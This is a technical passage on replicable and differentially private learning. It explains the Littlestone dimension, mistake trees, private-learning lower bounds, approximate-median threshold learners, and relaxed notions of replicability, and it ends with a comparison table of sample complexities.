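Zhang proved that a replicable learner needs about (ln M)²/(αρ²) examples for the hardest classes of M rules. This formula does not cover infinite classes. Some of them have replicable learners and others don't, and the VC dimension does not determine which. Larsen and colleagues note that a class has a replicable learner exactly when its *Littlestone dimension*, a measure Nick Littlestone introduced in the 1980s to study online learning, is finite. The same condition determines whether the class has an (ε, δ)-differentially private learner with a small positive δ.

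### Mistake trees

A *mistake tree* is a plan for an adversary who shows a learner one example at a time. Each internal node holds an example and has one branch for the label 0 and one for the label 1. A class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives each example on the path the label of the branch taken. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if the class shatters complete trees of every depth.

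Thresholds on the points 1 to 7 have eight possible cut-offs. The adversary starts with the point 4. The next point is 2 if the label of 4 is 1, and 6 if it is 0. The third point is the odd number that separates the two remaining cut-offs. For example, the labels 0 for 4, 1 for 6 and 0 for 5 leave only the cut-off 6. The adversary can declare all three predictions wrong and still be consistent with some threshold, so even the best learner makes three mistakes.

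No tree can be deeper than this, because a tree of depth t has 2^t leaves and each leaf needs its own rule. Two leaves cannot share a rule because their paths split at some node and give the example there different labels. There are N+1 thresholds on N points, so the Littlestone dimension is log₂(N+1), rounded down, which is 19 for a million points. The real line has enough points for a tree of any depth, so the dimension is infinite there. The VC dimension is 1 in all these cases.

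A learner can always limit its mistakes to the Littlestone dimension d. For each new example, the *standard optimal algorithm* groups the remaining rules by the label they give it and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their two trees under the example would make a tree of depth d+1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining rules. At dimension 0, only one rule remains, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

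Infinite classes can have a small Littlestone dimension. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, 2026) considers rules that label a vector 1 if it lies in a certain subspace of dimension at most d. This class has Littlestone dimension exactly d, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. An online learner that predicts 1 only for vectors in the span of the positive examples so far makes at most d mistakes, because each mistake adds a dimension to the span. More generally, *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020) points out that polynomial equations of a fixed degree define classes of finite Littlestone dimension. Inequalities can make the dimension infinite, as they do for half-spaces.

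### Why a private learner needs a finite dimension

Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018) proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* that a private learner for a class of Littlestone dimension d needs at least on the order of log* d examples. The *iterated logarithm* log* d is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring d down to 1 or less. It is 4 for d = 65,536 and only 5 for d = 2^65,536. It grows extremely slowly but without limit, so no finite sample is enough to privately learn a class of infinite dimension.

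The proof reduces every class to thresholds. By a theorem of the logician Saharon Shelah, a class of dimension d contains about log₂ d rules that behave like thresholds on some set of about log₂ d ordered points. It is then enough to show that a private learner for thresholds on N points needs on the order of log* N examples. Let m be the sample size:

1. Ramsey's theorem, which finds regular patterns in large structures, gives a subset of the points on which the learner behaves uniformly. The probability that it labels a point x with 1 depends almost entirely on how many sample points lie to the left of x.
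2. An accurate learner usually labels the left end 0 and the right end 1. Somewhere in between, the probability of the label 1 has to jump by at least 1/(4m) from one side of a sample point to the other.
3. Move that sample point across a long gap between its neighbours. The jump moves with it, so anyone who saw outputs from enough runs could locate the point by binary search.
4. All these datasets differ in a single record, so privacy keeps their output distributions close. Each possible answer of the binary search then has a substantial probability on every one of the datasets. If there were more than about 2^(m² log² m) positions, apart from a constant in the exponent, these probabilities would add up to more than 1.

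The uniform subset in step 1 has size roughly equal to the logarithm of N iterated m times. This is too large for step 4 unless m is at least of order log* N. The theorem applies to ε = 0.1 and δ up to about 1/(m² log m).

A replicable learner cannot do better, because the block vote would turn it into a private learner for any δ, using more data by a factor of order log(1/δ). A class of infinite Littlestone dimension therefore has no replicable learner.

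### Why a finite dimension makes one output recur

Bun, Livni and Moran proved that every class with finite Littlestone dimension can be learned with approximate differential privacy. They first built a globally stable learner, which returns one particular rule with a fixed positive probability.

Suppose the true rule is f, and run the standard optimal algorithm on random examples. If it makes d mistakes, it has found f exactly, since otherwise an adversary could force one more. If it makes fewer, its final rule may vary from sample to sample. The construction forces the missing mistakes with *random contests*:

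1. Run the algorithm on two separate samples to get two rules.
2. If the two rules often coincide, some rule already recurs, and the construction stops.
3. Otherwise, pick an example on which the rules differ, and guess its label by flipping a coin.
4. One of the two rules contradicts the guess. Add the guessed example to the sample that produced this rule, which forces the algorithm to make another mistake.

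The next round adds fresh data to two of these extended samples and compares them. After d rounds the algorithm has made d mistakes, so if all the guesses match f, it must return f.

Each round uses two sequences from the round before, and the proof requires correct guesses in both, for a total of 2^d − 1. The probability that all of them are correct is 1/128 for d = 3 and about one in two billion for d = 5. It does not depend on the data distribution or the number of rules. The round at which a rule starts to recur is unknown, so the learner picks a round at random, which lowers the probability of success by another factor of d + 1.

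A rule that recurs with probability g also has an error of at most ln(1/g)/n. This is because the final rule always fits the last batch of n fresh examples, and a rule with error α fits such a batch with probability (1−α)^n. For g = 1/128 and n = 100, the bound is 4.9 per cent.

Private selection among many runs then gives a private learner. Its sample size was doubly exponential in d. According to Moran and Yan, later work reduced this to about d⁶ in 2021 and d⁵ in 2026. In October 2026 they brought it down to order

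(d · log(d/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε).

For classes whose VC dimension is also d, the growth in d is optimal up to the logarithmic factor, because even an ordinary learner needs on the order of d examples.

Their method builds candidate rules from the sample and chooses among them. This normally puts privacy at risk, because adding one record can create a new candidate. For subspaces, the candidates are the spans of positive examples. The algorithm scores each one by the number of positive examples it contains, plus a bonus of λ = 1 + (2/ε) · ln(8/δ) for every dimension it leaves out. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the bonus is about 33. A new record u can add a candidate V only by extending an existing candidate W by one dimension. V contains one more example than W but gets one fewer bonus, so the algorithm picks V with δ/8 times the probability of W. The parameter δ covers this small probability.

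Ghazi and colleagues built a shared-seed learner for user-level privacy, which extends the equivalence between private and online learning to replicable learning. The same classes can therefore be learned privately, replicably and online.

### Thresholds and the approximate median

An ordinary learner can learn a threshold on the real line by returning the smallest number labelled 1 in its sample. With 90 examples, this cut-off has error at most 0.05 with probability 99 per cent. No finite number of examples is enough for a replicable learner, even if the thresholds are restricted to whole numbers.

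Rounding to a random grid fails here because the learner does not know the scale of the data, so all the examples may lie between two grid points. Two runs must agree on a scale to choose a suitable grid width, and choosing among N possible scales is again a problem about ordered points.

On a finite set of N points, this regress ends, and Impagliazzo and colleagues (2022) give an algorithm that uses this to find an *approximate median*, a value with close to half of the distribution on each side. This is enough to learn thresholds. The learner draws batches of 60 examples and records the smallest example with label 1 in each. This cut-off has error above α = 0.05 in fewer than 5 per cent of batches. Any value with at least 10 per cent of these cut-offs on each side, such as an approximate median, is therefore accurate.

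In outline, the median algorithm writes each point as a string of log₂ N bits and proceeds as follows:

1. Draw pairs of records, and count how many leading bits each pair has in common.
2. Find an approximate median ℓ of these counts by the same method. The counts range only from 0 to log₂ N.
3. Use the heavy-hitters algorithm to find a common prefix of length ℓ.
4. Consider the block of points with this prefix, and choose its start, middle or end by estimating how much of the distribution lies on each side.

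If ℓ is an exact median, at least one of the three cuts has at least 14.6 per cent of the distribution on each side. At least half of the pairs share ℓ bits, so some prefix of length ℓ has probability at least 1/2. At most half share more than ℓ bits, so neither half of the block of values with that prefix has probability above √(1/2), or about 0.707. If more than 14.6 per cent of the distribution lies to the left or right of the block, the cut at that end has at least 14.6 per cent on each side. Otherwise the middle cut does, because each side of it contains at most 14.6 per cent from outside the block and 70.7 per cent from inside.

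This guarantee weakens at each level because ℓ is only an approximate median. The algorithm restores accuracy by using medians of batches instead of single records, which multiplies the data needed at every level. Each level replaces N with log₂ N, so there are about log* N levels, and the sample size grows exponentially in log* N. For 64-bit numbers, log* N is 5.

In theory, starting from a private algorithm takes fewer examples. Bun, Livni and Moran cite private threshold learners that need a number of examples only polynomial in log* N, and the conversion through correlated sampling at most roughly squares that number. The bound of Alon and colleagues, combined with the block vote, shows that a replicable learner needs at least about log* N examples, up to a smaller logarithmic factor, so some growth with N is unavoidable.

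The difficulty disappears if the learner knows how the examples are distributed, because it can then place the possible cut-offs at known quantiles. Zhang proves that in this case a class of VC dimension v needs at most on the order of

(v^(3/2) · log(1/α)/ρ + log(1/β))/α

examples when some rule fits the labels, even if the class is infinite.

### Noisy labels and the number of shared bits

The contests assume that some rule in the class fits all the labels. Hopkins and Moran extended the result to the agnostic setting:

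1. Draw several batches of examples and ignore their labels.
2. For each batch, go through every labelling that some rule in the class could give it, and run a globally stable learner for noise-free labels on each version.
3. Test the resulting rules on fresh labelled examples. Discard those with a high error and those that rarely appeared.
4. Return one of the remaining rules at random.

One of the labellings comes from the best rule in the class, so the learner's recurring output for that rule almost always survives. If L rules survive, the final output is that recurring output with probability about 1/L. The random-threshold method described earlier then needs about log₂ L shared bits for two runs to agree more than half the time.

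The VC dimension limits the number of labellings. A class of VC dimension 2 can label 1,000 points in at most 500,501 ways, which takes 19 bits to index. With 2,000 points the limit is about 2 million, or 21 bits, so doubling the batch adds one bit for each unit of VC dimension. For a class of Littlestone dimension d and VC dimension v, the total number of shared bits is

poly(d) + O(v · log(1/α)),

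where poly(d) is a polynomial in d. The number of examples is exponential in a polynomial of d, and polynomial in 1/α and log(1/β). Some dependence on α is necessary, since an earlier result by Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues had shown that for infinite classes with noisy labels, no fixed number of shared bits is enough for every α.

Hopkins and Moran also show that when the Littlestone dimension is infinite, no replicable learner can do even slightly better than guessing. If one could, the replicable boosting method of Impagliazzo and colleagues would turn it into an accurate learner for noise-free labels. The block vote would then make that learner private, which would contradict the theorem of Alon and colleagues.

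### Agreement on each fixed input

The three looser requirements in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* make every class of finite VC dimension learnable, including thresholds on the real line. One of them, pointwise replicability, requires two runs to agree on any fixed input x with probability above 1−ρ. To achieve this, Hopkins and colleagues train about 1/ρ² rules on separate samples and compute the share that label x with 1. As in the cut-off survey, the seed supplies a random cut-off between 0 and 1, but here each x has its own. The final label is 1 if the share reaches the cut-off. With 400 rules, the shares in two runs differ by at most about 0.028 on average, so the runs disagree on a given input at most about 2.8 per cent of the time.

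This method alone can be inaccurate. Suppose two inputs are equally common and both have label 1, and the class has two rules, each wrong on a different input. The best error is then 1/2. If training returns each rule half the time, about half of the runs label each input 1, and with probability 1/4 both inputs get the label 0, which gives an error of 1. An anonymous reviewer found this counterexample to an earlier version of the proof.

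The corrected algorithm treats common inputs separately and learns each of their labels directly. The remaining inputs are all rare, so their random errors average out. An input counts as common if its probability is above roughly α². Such an input appears once in every 1/α² examples, and finding its majority label replicably takes about 1/(α²ρ²) appearances. With noisy labels, the total is therefore about

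d/(ρ²α²) + 1/(ρ²α⁴)

for VC dimension d, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is necessary for every class. The proof hides one unknown coin among d points that a learner cannot tell apart, so all d points need enough data for a replicable coin test.

In September 2026, Zhang (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*, showed that the second term is unnecessary. In October, an extended version of the paper established the optimal rate for all small values of α, β and ρ. On finite and countable domains, it is

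d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α²,

up to a constant factor. For d = 100 and α = ρ = 0.05, the first term is 16 million, while the term that Zhang removed is 64 million.

Zhang's learner also averages many rules, but it coordinates the rounding. The seed gives every input its own position on a clock. As the clock turns, each input has the label 1 for a fraction of the cycle equal to its averaged prediction, so the error averaged over the cycle equals the error of the averaged prediction. On separate validation data, the learner tracks the accumulated gain in accuracy over the cycle. It then uses one more shared random number to choose among the moments when this total is reaching a new maximum. This is more stable than always taking the best time, which a few new examples could move far away. For inputs with clearly biased labels, the learner moves the predictions towards the majority label beforehand.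 At the end, the learner checks its rule on fresh data and replaces the rule in the rare cases where it is inaccurate, which is why β appears only in the second term.

Both algorithms drop the requirement that two runs agree on the whole rule, and they need a shared random number for every possible input. Hopkins and colleagues give a version that needs only finitely many shared random bits and works on any domain, including the real line, but its sample size grows as d/(ρ⁴α⁷).

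### Agreement on most inputs, or with shared data

Approximate replicability asks that, with probability at least 1−ρ, the two rules differ on at most a fraction γ of the distribution. The learner is similar, but it must be fully replicable on inputs with probability above about γ, because a single disagreement there would break the guarantee. With noisy labels, its sample size is about d/(γ²α²) plus terms that do not depend on d. It must be at least about d/((ρ+γ)²α²). For thresholds on the real line, a special learner needs only about

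1/(ρ²α²) + 1/γ²

examples, or about 160,000 for ρ = γ = α = 0.05, ignoring logarithmic factors. It relies on estimated quantiles, which may differ slightly between runs as long as few examples fall between them. When some rule fits the labels and ρ and γ are constants, approximate replicability costs almost nothing, since about d/α examples are enough, as for an ordinary learner.

The two rules can still disagree on a particular person's case, and nobody can tell from one rule where the disagreements lie.

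Semi-replicability still requires exact agreement between the two runs but gives both the same pool of unlabelled examples. The learner lists one rule for each way the class can label the pool, which leaves about (d/α)^(O(d)) candidates, and then applies a replicable learner for finite classes. For thresholds, the learner only has to choose a gap between pool points, so 200 shared points leave 201 candidate cut-offs, and the two runs no longer have to find the scale of the data separately.

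This takes about d/α shared examples and d²/(ρ²α²) labelled ones. For d = 100 and α = ρ = 0.05, that is 2,000 shared examples and 1.6 billion labelled ones, 100 times the main term for pointwise agreement. The number of labelled examples is optimal for every class up to logarithmic factors, no matter how large the shared pool is. For some classes, such as combinations of d thresholds, the shared pool must also contain on the order of d/α examples. The teams must obtain a common pool from the population they are studying, which may be easy for public text or images and hard for medical records.

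### What happens to the link with privacy

Unlike full replicability, pointwise and approximate replicability do not imply differential privacy. Thresholds on the real line can be learned under either notion but cannot be learned privately. The block vote fails because each block may return a slightly different rule, so no single rule gets enough votes.

Pointwise agreement still has a weaker link to privacy, through *private prediction*. Dwork and Feldman introduced this notion in 2018 to protect the training data when an algorithm reveals one predicted label instead of the whole rule. Rules learned from different blocks of data can vote on the label of a single input even if they disagree on other inputs. Hopkins and colleagues note that a private predictor could also be turned into a replicable one, but the sample size would then grow with d² instead of d.

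Semi-replicability is linked to a modified form of differential privacy. The block vote turns a semi-replicable learner into a *semi-private* one, which protects the labelled data but treats the shared pool as public. Hopkins and colleagues use this conversion to prove that the shared pool must be large, since too small a pool would produce a semi-private learner where none can exist.

The table compares the requirements for a class of VC dimension d with noisy labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

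| Two runs must agree on | Labelled examples | Which classes | Privacy counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | at least d²/(ρ²α²) | Finite Littlestone dimension | Differential privacy |
| Each fixed input, with probability 1−ρ | d/(ρ²α²) + log(1/β)/α² on countable domains | Finite VC dimension | Private prediction |
| All but a fraction γ of inputs | d/(γ²α²), plus terms without d | Finite VC dimension | No general conversion to differential privacy |
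| Every input, with a shared pool of d/α unlabelled examples | d²/(ρ²α²) | Finite VC dimension | Semi-private learning |
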